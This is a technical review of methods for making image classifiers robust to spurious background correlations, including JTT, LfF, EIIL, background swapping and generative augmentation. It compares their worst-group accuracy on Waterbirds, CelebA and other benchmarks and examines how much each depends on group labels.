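With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority images make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the training set. Using the errors to find minority images works only if the network doesn't fit its training images too well, since a network that fits them all makes no errors.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method (JTT) from two rounds of ERM:

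1. Train an identification network on all the training images for T passes.
2. Collect every training image that it misclassifies. This is the error set E.
3. Train a final network, counting each image in E λ times and every other image once.

The final network minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

JTT adds two settings, T and λ, to those of ERM. On Waterbirds, the best values were T = 60 and λ = 100, with the strong weight penalty on both networks. On CelebA, the best values were T = 1 and λ = 50. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high for T between 40 and 60 but dropped outside that range.

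| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

JTT closes about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, but average accuracy falls from 97.3% to 93.3%. The ERM baseline in this comparison may be too low. Idrissi and colleagues searched longer for hyperparameters and got worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA with ERM, both within about 1.5 points of JTT.

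### How the error set changes the training mix

Liu and colleagues used the hidden group labels to check which images the identification network had put in the error set. The set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and these images made up 19.1% of the set. The published rates imply that about 49 waterbirds on land were in the error set and about seven were not. With λ = 100, each of the 49 counts as 100 images, so the group counts as about 4,907 images in total.

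| Group | Training images | In the error set | Effective count | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |

The groups are still unequal, but the background now predicts the label only weakly. Reweighting changed the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to about 75%, and the share of landbirds on water from 5% to about 64%.

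More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background is not misleading. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. The simple formula above ignores class imbalance and assumes that the network gets nearly every minority image wrong, but this network misclassified only about half of them. As a result, minority images make up about 46% of the error set, not the 72% the formula gives.

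Including these waterbirds in the error set helps. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. This may have happened because the removal reversed the correlation between bird type and background. Based on the counts, if λ stayed at 100, only 18% of waterbirds would be on water after the removal, compared with 64% of landbirds.

Another test replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that JTT works by approximately reweighting groups, and that it hardly matters which images within a group the identification network gets wrong.

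Liu and colleagues tested updating the error set while the final network trained. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes, 72.1% with one every 20, 86.8% with one every 30 and 88.6% with one every 50. They conclude that the error set should stay fixed, but their best result came from updating it every 50 passes, so the experiment shows only that frequent updates do harm. One likely reason is that an exception loses its extra weight as soon as the network gets it right.

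### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (2020) introduced an earlier method (LfF) that trains a biased network and a debiased network side by side. The biased network uses a loss that encourages it to rely on whatever it learns first. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, this loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

with q between 0 and 1. The gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, the value that Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence on training and an image with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The exceptions therefore do little to correct the biased network's reliance on the background.

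The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each image weighted by

$$W=\frac{L_{\text{biased}}}{L_{\text{biased}}+L_{\text{debiased}}}$$

where the L's are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that image. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05 and the debiased network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7, the weight is 0.13.

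Liu and colleagues report that LfF had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, below JTT on both. They say interleaving the updates of two networks tends to make training unstable. The comparison doesn't show whether this caused the lower accuracy, because LfF also uses a different loss and changes the weights on training examples throughout training.

*Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) explains that LfF assumes a bias is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the true signal. If the bird were easier to learn than the background, the biased network would learn the bird first and make its errors on birds that are hard to recognise.

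### EIIL

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, which divides the training images into two "environments" and then trains a classifier to work equally well in both. This can stop the classifier from relying on a spurious feature only if that feature predicts the label better in one environment than in the other.

EIIL starts with a trained reference model, usually from ERM, and gives every image a probability of belonging to each environment. It adjusts these probabilities until the reference model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible. One measure of the violation in an environment e is

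$$\left(\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,R_e(\alpha f)\Big|_{\alpha=1}\right)^{2}$$

where R_e is the average loss in the environment and α multiplies all the model's scores. If the scores are already at the right scale for that environment, the derivative is zero.

For example, a reference model that uses only the background might give a score of +ln 19 for water and −ln 19 for land, which are the log odds when the classes are balanced and 95% of backgrounds match the label. In an environment where a proportion a of the backgrounds match, the derivative is (0.95 − a) ln 19. If EIIL divided the images at random, a would be 0.95 in both environments and the penalty would be zero. If it put all the images with mismatched backgrounds in one environment and the rest in the other, the penalties would be about 7.8 and 0.02. Maximising the penalty therefore separates the mismatched images from the rest.

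The second stage trains a new model on the inferred environments, using an invariance penalty or group DRO. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a later account of EIIL, notes that the first stage can use other invariant-learning objectives.

In synthetic experiments, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) found useful environments only when its reference model relied on the spurious feature. A better reference model, one that already used the core feature, would make errors for other reasons, and EIIL would divide the data according to those reasons.

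Published worst-group accuracies for EIIL on Waterbirds conflict. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) lists 78.7%, while *Discovering Latent Groups* lists 87.3%. Both figures come from earlier papers. The difference is far larger than sampling error. EIIL is much worse than JTT on Waterbirds by the first figure, but about as good by the second. For CelebA, the two papers list 83.3% and 81.3%, respectively.

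### Correct-n-Contrast

Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), from 2022, also begins with an ERM network but uses its predictions to choose pairs of images. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) describes the ERM network as identifying images that share a class but differ in the spurious feature. Two waterbirds would make such a pair if the network classified one as a waterbird and the other as a landbird, since their backgrounds probably differ. Contrastive learning then trains a network to give the two images similar features.

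JTT changes how much each image counts in training, whereas CnC directly penalises differences between the features of a duck on a pond and a duck in a forest. *Discovering Latent Groups* reports worst-group accuracies for CnC of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. CnC leads JTT by 1.8 points on Waterbirds, which is about one standard error if the two methods are treated as tested on separate images. Its 7.7-point lead on CelebA is about two standard errors and brings it level with group DRO.

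### Spreading a few labels

Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), also from 2022, trains a model to predict backgrounds, using a small set of images with known backgrounds rather than relying on a classifier's mistakes. It applies this model to the training images without background labels, then trains a robust classifier with the predicted groups. Ghosal and Li list worst-group accuracies for SSA of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA.

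Their method, PG-DRO, keeps the uncertainty in these predictions. If the background model gives a picture of a lake shore a 70% chance of showing water, 70% of the picture's loss goes to the water group and 30% to the land group. Group DRO then uses these divided losses. PG-DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.0%, compared with 90.7% for group DRO with a true group label on every training image. The two results are effectively equal, which suggests that on this dataset, group labels on the 1,199 validation images are enough to predict those of the training images.

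Even fewer labels can work. Ghosal and Li compared the methods with group labels on only part of the Waterbirds validation set.

| Share of validation images with group labels | JTT | SSA | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 89.2% |

Five percent of the validation set is about 60 images, of which about seven would be waterbirds on land. JTT uses the 60 images only to compare settings, and each of the seven birds accounts for about 14 points of that group's measured accuracy. SSA and PG-DRO can instead use all 60 images to learn to recognise water backgrounds, whichever bird is in the foreground.

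When groups are defined by race or gender, predicting an image's group may mean inferring something that people chose not to disclose. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) avoids such prediction for this reason. Its method keeps the known labels and assigns the other images to groups to maximise the worst group's loss, while keeping the group sizes close to those in the labelled sample. If the true assignment is among those allowed, the resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss that group DRO would minimise. Because the assignments are chosen to maximise this loss, they are not reliable estimates of any individual's group.

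### What happens when the validation labels are withheld?

JTT, LfF, EIIL and CnC need no group labels on the training images, but the results above depend on group labels on the validation images. The researchers tried many settings and used these labels to select the ones with the best worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues also selected settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

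| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the validation labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, to below that of ERM networks tuned with those labels. LfF loses more. Each method uses the same training algorithm in both columns, so the losses come entirely from the choice of settings.

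Liu and colleagues found that choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. An identification network trained that way can learn to classify the exceptions correctly, so they drop out of the error set. Choosing by average accuracy may also lead to a small λ, since JTT with λ set to 1 is the same as ERM.

Papers are often imprecise about whether a method depends on group labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, list JTT among methods that use no group labels for training or validation, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' own account of JTT. Mitchell and colleagues say that their method needs no group labels "at either training or testing time", but they choose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy. They acknowledge this and add that the rival methods do the same. A claim to work "without group labels" can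 therefore mean different things, and only a method that needs no group labels for either training or choosing its settings could be used on a dataset whose groups nobody has labelled.

### Three recent methods

*Discovering Latent Groups*, published in June 2026, uses no group labels at any stage. Its method, neural classification trees (NCT), begins with one output for each class. After a round of training, it splits each output into an "easy" one for the images the network classified correctly and a "hard" one for those it got wrong. With two classes, this gives four outputs, which become the labels for the next round of training, and the process can repeat. For a new image, the network picks the output with the highest score and reports its class.

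NCT sorts the validation images by predicted output and uses the lowest accuracy among these sets, in place of worst-group accuracy, to choose settings and decide when to stop splitting. It reaches 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. After the first split, the hard landbird output received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird output received 74% of the waterbirds on land. The easy landbird output kept 92% of the landbirds on land. If these rates apply to the training set, the remaining 8% are about 270 images, more than the roughly 150 landbirds on water in the hard output. The hard outputs have a far higher proportion of exceptions than the training set, but they do not consist only of minority-group images.

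Li and colleagues examine where images lie in the network's feature space instead of whether the network misclassifies them. They compute the centre of each class and check whether each image is closer to the other class's centre. In their simplified model, each image has a first coordinate of +B or −B for the background and a second of +1 or −1 for the bird. When 95% of each class appears on its usual background, the waterbirds' centre is (0.9B, 1) and the landbirds' is (−0.9B, −1).

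If B = 1.5, a waterbird on land is at (−1.5, 1). Its squared distance is 8.1 from the waterbird centre and 4.0 from the landbird centre, so the method correctly marks it as an exception. If B = 1, the distances are 3.6 and 4.0, and the method misses it. The general condition for 95% pairing is

$$0.9\,B^2>1$$

so the background has to be at least about 5% stronger than the bird. The method then averages the two subsets of each class with equal weight, which cancels the background, and learns to rescale the features so that images move towards this average. Finally, it trains a new classifier on equal draws from the two subsets.

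Its worst-group accuracy is 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. In a version without the final retraining, replacing the images in the two subsets with random ones reduced the Waterbirds result to 74.0%, so the split matters. But Li and colleagues learn the rescaling from validation data, and someone used knowledge of the groups to balance the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. The theory is also hard to apply to that set. If the class centres come from evenly paired images, the 0.9 in the theory's condition becomes zero, and no strength of background can satisfy the condition.

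A third method, *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), scores each training image by how much more similar it is to the average features of its own class than to those of the other class. It puts the lower-scoring half of the images in one environment and the rest in another, then penalises differences in loss between the two. On Waterbirds, images with a background atypical of their class make up only 5% of the training images, so they can fill at most about 10% of the lower-scoring half.

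ProME reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, but like DFR, it finishes by fitting a new last layer to validation images with group labels. In one comparison with matched settings, worst-group accuracy before this step was 78.9% when the environments came from the network being trained and 69.0% when they came from a fixed reference network. After the last layer was refitted, the accuracies were 90.3% and 90.6%, respectively. The 93.1% is therefore poor evidence that inferring environments helps, especially since DFR reached 92.9% after ordinary ERM.

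*Discovering Latent Groups* also lists two older label-free methods. GEORGE (2020) finds groups by clustering the features of an ERM network, and *ExMap* clusters heat maps of what influenced the network's predictions. The table lists worst-group accuracies and how each method uses group labels.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
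| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Li and colleagues | None directly, but learns from the evenly split validation set | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| LfF | Choosing settings | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| EIIL | Choosing settings | 78.7% or 87.3% | 83.3% or 81.3% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| CnC | Choosing settings | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| SSA | Predicting groups | 89.0% | 89.8% |
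| PG-DRO | Predicting groups and choosing settings | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| ProME | Fitting the last layer and choosing the network | 93.1% | 89.3% |

On Waterbirds, methods that use no group labels now reach about the same worst-group accuracy as methods that use some. On CelebA, the best result without labels is about four points below the best result with them, a difference of little more than one standard error. These figures come from different papers, which used different hyperparameter searches. Later work has tested ways of choosing hyperparameters without group labels across many methods.

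### Why the data alone can't identify the spurious feature

All of these methods need some assumption about which feature is spurious, and no amount of training data can replace it. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version of Waterbirds with 100% pairing, every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land, so a training set for recognising birds is identical to one for recognising backgrounds, apart from the label names. A method that sees only the images and labels must therefore produce the same classifier for both tasks.

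That classifier must then label a waterbird on land. The first label is right for the bird and wrong for the background, and the second is the reverse. Its accuracies on this group for the two tasks therefore add up to 100%, so no method can achieve worst-group accuracy above 50% on both.

Training images whose background doesn't match the bird can help identify the core feature, but only with a further assumption, such as that every label is correct. In the usual Waterbirds training set, the background predicts the wrong label for 240 images, while the bird should never do so. Someone who trusts every label can therefore infer that the feature with no exceptions is the core one. Now suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong at random. A classifier that uses only the background would misclassify about 228 correctly labelled images with mismatched backgrounds and about 228 mislabelled images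 with ordinary backgrounds. Its errors don't distinguish the two kinds, and JTT would count both 100 times.

Most of the methods above identify the spurious feature by assuming that it is the one a network learns first or relies on most. Wang and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both acknowledge that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Discovering Latent Groups* warns that NCT will fail to isolate the minority groups if their features are easy to learn. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that treat simple features as spurious. On a dataset of coloured digits, a method that discards colour works when the task is to read the digit but fails when the task is to name the colour.

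Their own assumption, that the spurious feature is the stronger one, faces the same problem. They tested it by reversing the CelebA task, so that gender was the label and hair colour the spurious feature. Compared with ERM, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%. The method did no serious harm, but ERM had left only a small gap to close. A harder test would be a task where the core feature is the stronger one and ERM still fails on a rare group for some other reason.

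## Does editing the backgrounds of training images help?

Reweighting and group DRO change how much each training image counts towards the loss but leave the images themselves unchanged. An engineer can instead edit the images, cutting out each object and pasting it onto a randomly chosen background, and then train with ordinary ERM. The background then no longer predicts the label, so relying on it no longer lowers the average loss. Editing can also create images of waterbirds on land when the training set has no such images, which reweighting cannot do.

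### Training on random backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on the others. In the three Mixed versions, each object is pasted onto a background from its own class (Same), a random class (Rand) or the next class on the list (Next).

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
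| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |
| Objects on black | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% |
| Original, about four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or 18.0 if calculated from its table. The background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, fell from 20.2 points to almost exactly zero.

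Accuracy on the original images fell by 12.7 points. Some loss is expected when a network ignores backgrounds, because they provide useful evidence. The Mixed-Same network, which trained on suitable backgrounds, scored only 75.0% on the originals, so about 10.9 of the 12.7 points come with the cutting and pasting, and only about 1.8 with the switch from suitable backgrounds to random ones. Only the test-set cut-outs were checked by hand, so the training images probably include objects with missing parts or leftover scenery.

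Replacing backgrounds with mismatched ones helps only if they are chosen at random. The Mixed-Next network learned the new pairing between objects and backgrounds, and did badly on images without it. Removing the background doesn't work either. The network trained on objects against black did worse on random backgrounds than the one trained on ordinary images, presumably because its training images had no scenery to ignore.

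The last row complicates the case for editing. The network trained on about four times as many ordinary images was more accurate than the Mixed-Rand network in every column, but it still had a background gap of 14.3 points. A network can therefore have a larger gap and still classify the most mismatched pictures more accurately. Randomising the backgrounds of the larger set might have closed the gap and kept accuracy high on those pictures, but Xiao and colleagues don't report that experiment.

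### How automated background swapping works

Cutting out objects normally requires a mask or at least a bounding box for every image. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce this work by training a small network to find the object. On Waterbirds, their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

1. An annotator marks which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the bird in 287 training images. This took one person a little over four hours.
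2. A detector network learns from these images and marks the bird in the rest of the training set.
3. The program cuts out each bird, and an image-completion network called AOT-GAN fills the hole in the scenery.
4. During training, the program resizes, rotates and shifts a bird, pastes it onto a filled background from the collection, and trains the classifier on the result by ERM.

The detector estimates the probability that each square contains the bird. The method applies one threshold to this probability to keep scenery out of the cut-out bird, and another to keep bird parts out of the background.

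Step 4 doesn't need background labels. The program picks one of the two classes at random, then picks a background from that class's images. The chance of getting water is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1{,}057}{1{,}113}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{184}{3{,}682}\approx 0.50$$

whichever bird is going on top. Drawing from all the backgrounds equally would give water only 26% of the time, but the chance would still be the same for both kinds of bird, so the correlation would disappear in that case too. Roder and Schweighofer tried both, and worst-group accuracy differed by half a point or less.

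### Waterbirds without its exceptions

They then trained each method on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without the 240 minority images. The table gives means over five runs with a pretrained ResNet-50. Average accuracy here is the raw test average.

| Method | Worst group, full set | Average, full set | Worst group, no minority images | Average, no minority images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
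| ERM | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

ERM's 33.4% is close to the 38.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured when every training image's background matched its class. Group DRO can't balance groups that are missing from the training data, and its worst-group accuracy falls by 54.6 points. DFR does even worse, presumably because the images used to train its new last layer also had no mismatched backgrounds.

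AutoBackSwap loses less than a point. As argued earlier, images and labels alone can't identify the spurious feature, but the 287 marked images add the missing information that the label refers to the bird. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's 2021 method also uses where the bird is, but it needs an exact mask for every training image. It penalises the network for recognising the class after the object has been removed.

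When the exceptions are present, the advantage is much less certain. Group DRO's 82.2% is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, perhaps because Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by average validation accuracy. The difference between 93.0% and 91.4% is within sampling error. AutoBackSwap's settings were also based partly on worst-group validation accuracy on the full dataset, so the method still depended partly on group labels.

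With a vision transformer as the classifier, AutoBackSwap scored 90.8% with the minority images and 89.8% without them. Its lead over the other methods grew, but those methods used settings adapted from the ResNet-50 without a new search.

### Generated vehicles and dogs

Roder and Schweighofer also used an image generator to build a benchmark called Spurious Vehicles. Its images show sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. Each vehicle type appears in only two kinds of scene in training and only in the other two at test time.

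ERM's worst-group accuracy was 9.5%, DFR's 9.2% and group DRO's 4.8%. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%, and Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5%. Replacing the detector's output with full segmentation masks raised AutoBackSwap's accuracy to 90.1%. Roder and Schweighofer infer that imperfect masks cause most of the remaining gap. But each test group has 256 images, so the 2.9-point gain is only about one standard error if we treat the two versions as tested on separate images.

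Results are more mixed on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds whose pictures also come from an image generator. Over six versions of the task, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 92.6%. On the easiest version with one main background per breed, it scored 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ERM and 91.9% for group DRO. That training set includes a background shared by all the breeds, which already weakens the correlation between breed and background. On the hardest version with two backgrounds per breed, AutoBackSwap beat ERM by 13 points but still scored only 64.3%.

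### Errors in the cut-outs

Roder and Schweighofer used the exact bird outlines that come with Waterbirds to test how accurate the hand-marked squares need to be. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when they marked every square containing even one bird pixel as "bird", but it fell sharply when they marked only squares completely filled by the bird. Generous marking leaves some of the old scenery attached to the bird, while strict marking cuts off the bird's edges and can leave them in the background, where they may end up beside a bird of the other class. An annotator who is unsure about a square should therefore mark it as "bird".

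Coarser grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 squares also did substantial harm, no matter how many images the annotator marked. The quality of the filling mattered much less. Filling the holes with AOT-GAN gave a worst-group accuracy only about two points higher than simpler methods, such as using the image's average colour.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can leave visible edges and put the objects in impossible places. *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) addresses both problems for networks that learn from unlabelled images. It tests blurring the object's border and keeps some original images in training to preserve context. The AutoBackSwap paper lists the lack of a step to match objects to scenes as a limitation of its method.

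### Masking what the first network used

Another approach hides parts of the image instead of replacing the background. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, first train a network fully by ERM and make a heat map for each training image. They then black out every location whose heat-map value exceeds

$$\mu+2\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's heat map. Finally, they train the same network on the masked images for one pass, at a low learning rate. A network that had relied on a patch of water would now have to find something else.

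The method needs no masks or group labels. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% for ERM to 86.4%, while average accuracy fell by one point. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0%. Background swapping would help little on CelebA because hair colour and gender are both features of the person, a point Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues make against methods that discard backgrounds.

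MaskTune hides whatever the first network used, whether or not it was spurious. If the heat map highlights the bird, the extra training pass could teach the network to rely more on the water. MaskTune also hides only the pixels whose heat-map values are at least two standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, these make up at most one fifth of the image, so most of a lake will usually stay visible.

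On ImageNet-9, MaskTune scored 91.1% on Mixed-Same and 78.6% on Mixed-Rand, a background gap of 12.5 points. The baseline, Xiao and colleagues' nine-class ResNet-50, had a gap of 14.3 points. Some of this modest improvement may come from pretraining rather than masking, because MaskTune started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a gap of only 6.0 points.

### Generating images of rare subgroups

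The generative approach makes whole new images instead of reusing existing birds. Luo and colleagues first cluster the CLIP features of the training images within each class, hoping that images with similar backgrounds will fall into the same cluster. They give each cluster its own invented word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, on prompts made of the class name and that word. They then use the generator to double the size of the training set, sampling rare clusters more often, and to make a small balanced set that replaces the real validation images in DFR.

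The clusters match the backgrounds only partly. On the combined Waterbirds training and validation sets, 93.7% of images shared the most common background of their cluster, compared with 86.0% if each class were a single cluster. Still, two of the clusters, with 25 training images each, appear to contain birds on the less common background for their class.

Separate experiments show which part of the method helps. The ranges cover three sizes of generated balanced set.

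| Training images | Balanced images for a new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Original and generic generated | None | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Original and targeted generated | None | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original | Generated | 84.1–88.6% | 79.5–82.6% | 62.6–73.4% |
| Original | Real | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
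| Original and targeted generated | Generated | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds, adding targeted images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points, about the same as the spread between ERM runs. Generic images, made from the class name alone, did not help. Most of the gain came from refitting the last layer, as in deep feature reweighting (DFR), rather than from better features. On CelebA, the generated balanced set seems to work better than the real one, but the comparison used a version of DFR without the weight penalty or the averaging over repeated draws. Full DFR reached 88.3% with real images.

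Other generative methods rely on more outside information. Luo and colleagues list 93.0% on Waterbirds for DDB, which uses a segmentation model and prior group information, and 78.7% for ASPIRE with ERM, which does not use group information.

Background swapping has a clear advantage over this approach when a class never appears on some background. Luo and colleagues generate images only from clusters found within each class, so if the training set had no waterbirds on land, they would have no such cluster to use. AutoBackSwap could still take the land from pictures of landbirds.

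### Cues outside the background

In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object near the car predict the label. The object's type matches the car's class 95% of the time, according to *Inference Dynamics*. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measured how much accuracy an ERM-trained ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues were misleading.

| Misleading cue | Change from ordinary accuracy of 98.5% |
|---|---|
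| Background | −8.3 points |
| Nearby object | −10.1 points |
| Both | −61.4 points |

The combined loss is more than three times the sum of the separate losses. When one cue is misleading, the other usually keeps the prediction correct. A test that changes only the background would therefore make this network look fairly robust, although its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%.

Whether background swapping would fix this depends on the mask. If the mask covers only the car, the nearby object counts as background, and swapping separates it from the label too. If the mask also covers the object, the cue stays in the image, and the network may rely on it more. No mask helps with a cue on the car itself, and Roder and Schweighofer warn that their method doesn't address spurious features in the foreground.

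### From pasted birds to photographs

Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for background swapping, because its test images are also cut-out birds pasted onto scenery. Training on pasted images makes the training set more like the test set, so any harm from pasting would be hard to see. On ImageNet-9, where the original test images are ordinary photographs, pasting came with a loss of about 11 points. AutoBackSwap's other benchmarks consist of generated images, so its results don't show how well it would work on photographs.

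The best evidence from real photographs comes from camera traps. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on pictures from 243 cameras and tested them on pictures from new cameras. They compared pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera with pasting them only onto backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and gives every species equal weight.

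| Training images | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Pasted onto backgrounds where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Both kinds of pasting improved the score on unedited photographs from new cameras, and neither reduced it on photographs from cameras used in training. The more selective kind helped more because it preserves information about habitat. Habitat can rule out some species, such as African elephants in Guatemala, and the vegetation may be the best evidence available when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

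Gao and colleagues analyse the trade-off in a linear model with unlimited pictures per camera. Let K be the extra error at new cameras from ignoring everything that varies between cameras. With D training cameras and p camera-dependent features, where D is less than p, the extra error without editing is at least

$$K\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

Adding cameras shrinks this lower bound but not K, so randomising the whole background has a drawback that more cameras can't remove. Randomising only the details that don't indicate habitat avoids this drawback, but requires knowing which details those are.

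Generated images also helped on photographs in MetaShift, where the 14.9-point gain of Luo and colleagues is more than three standard errors.

On the camera-trap images, editing narrowed the gap in score between familiar and new cameras only from 16.3 points to 13.7, partly because selective pasting also improved the score at familiar cameras. With a large CLIP model, which started from a higher score, the same editing raised the score at new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5.

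## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Published results for the same method on Waterbirds can differ by many points, even with the same ResNet-50. The table lists results from teams that trained the networks themselves. "Original" means the team proposed the method, and "rerun" means another team did.

| Method | Year of result | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst group | Average | Origin |
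|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2019 | No | No | 60.0% | 97.3% | Baseline, Sagawa and colleagues |
| ERM | 2022 | No | No | 74.9% | 98.1% | Baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ERM, corrected images | 2022 | No | No | 80.8% | 94.0% | Baseline, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues |
| ERM | 2021 | No | Yes | 85.5% | Not given | Baseline, Idrissi and colleagues |
| Group subsampling | 2021 | Yes | Yes | 89.1% | Not given | Baseline, Idrissi and colleagues |
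| Group DRO | 2019 | Yes | Yes | 90.5% | 93.7% | Original |
| Group DRO | 2021 | Yes | Yes | 87.1% | Not given | Rerun, Idrissi and colleagues |
| Group DRO, corrected images | 2022 | Yes | Yes | 89.3% | 94.4% | Rerun, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 2026 | Yes | Not for stopping | 82.2% | 94.8% | Rerun, Roder and Schweighofer |
| JTT | 2021 | No | Yes | 86.7% | 93.3% | Original |
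| JTT | 2021 | No | Yes | 85.6% | Not given | Rerun, Idrissi and colleagues |
| DFR | 2022 | No | To fit the last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | Original |
| MaskTune, corrected images | 2022 | No | No | 86.4% | 93.0% | Original |
| AutoBackSwap | 2026 | No | For some settings | 93.0% | 95.0% | Original |

The table leaves out figures that papers copied from one another, such as the two conflicting results for EIIL. A copied figure comes from an experiment with its own settings and level of access to group labels, so it can't be compared directly with the new results beside it.

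Papers calculate average accuracy in different ways. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for ERM, as did Roder and Schweighofer, but their averages were 98.1% and 93.6% respectively. This is probably because the first average is adjusted to the mix of groups in the training set, while the second is the raw test average. The worst-group gap is therefore 23.2 points in the first paper and 18.7 in the second, though the networks may be equally good.

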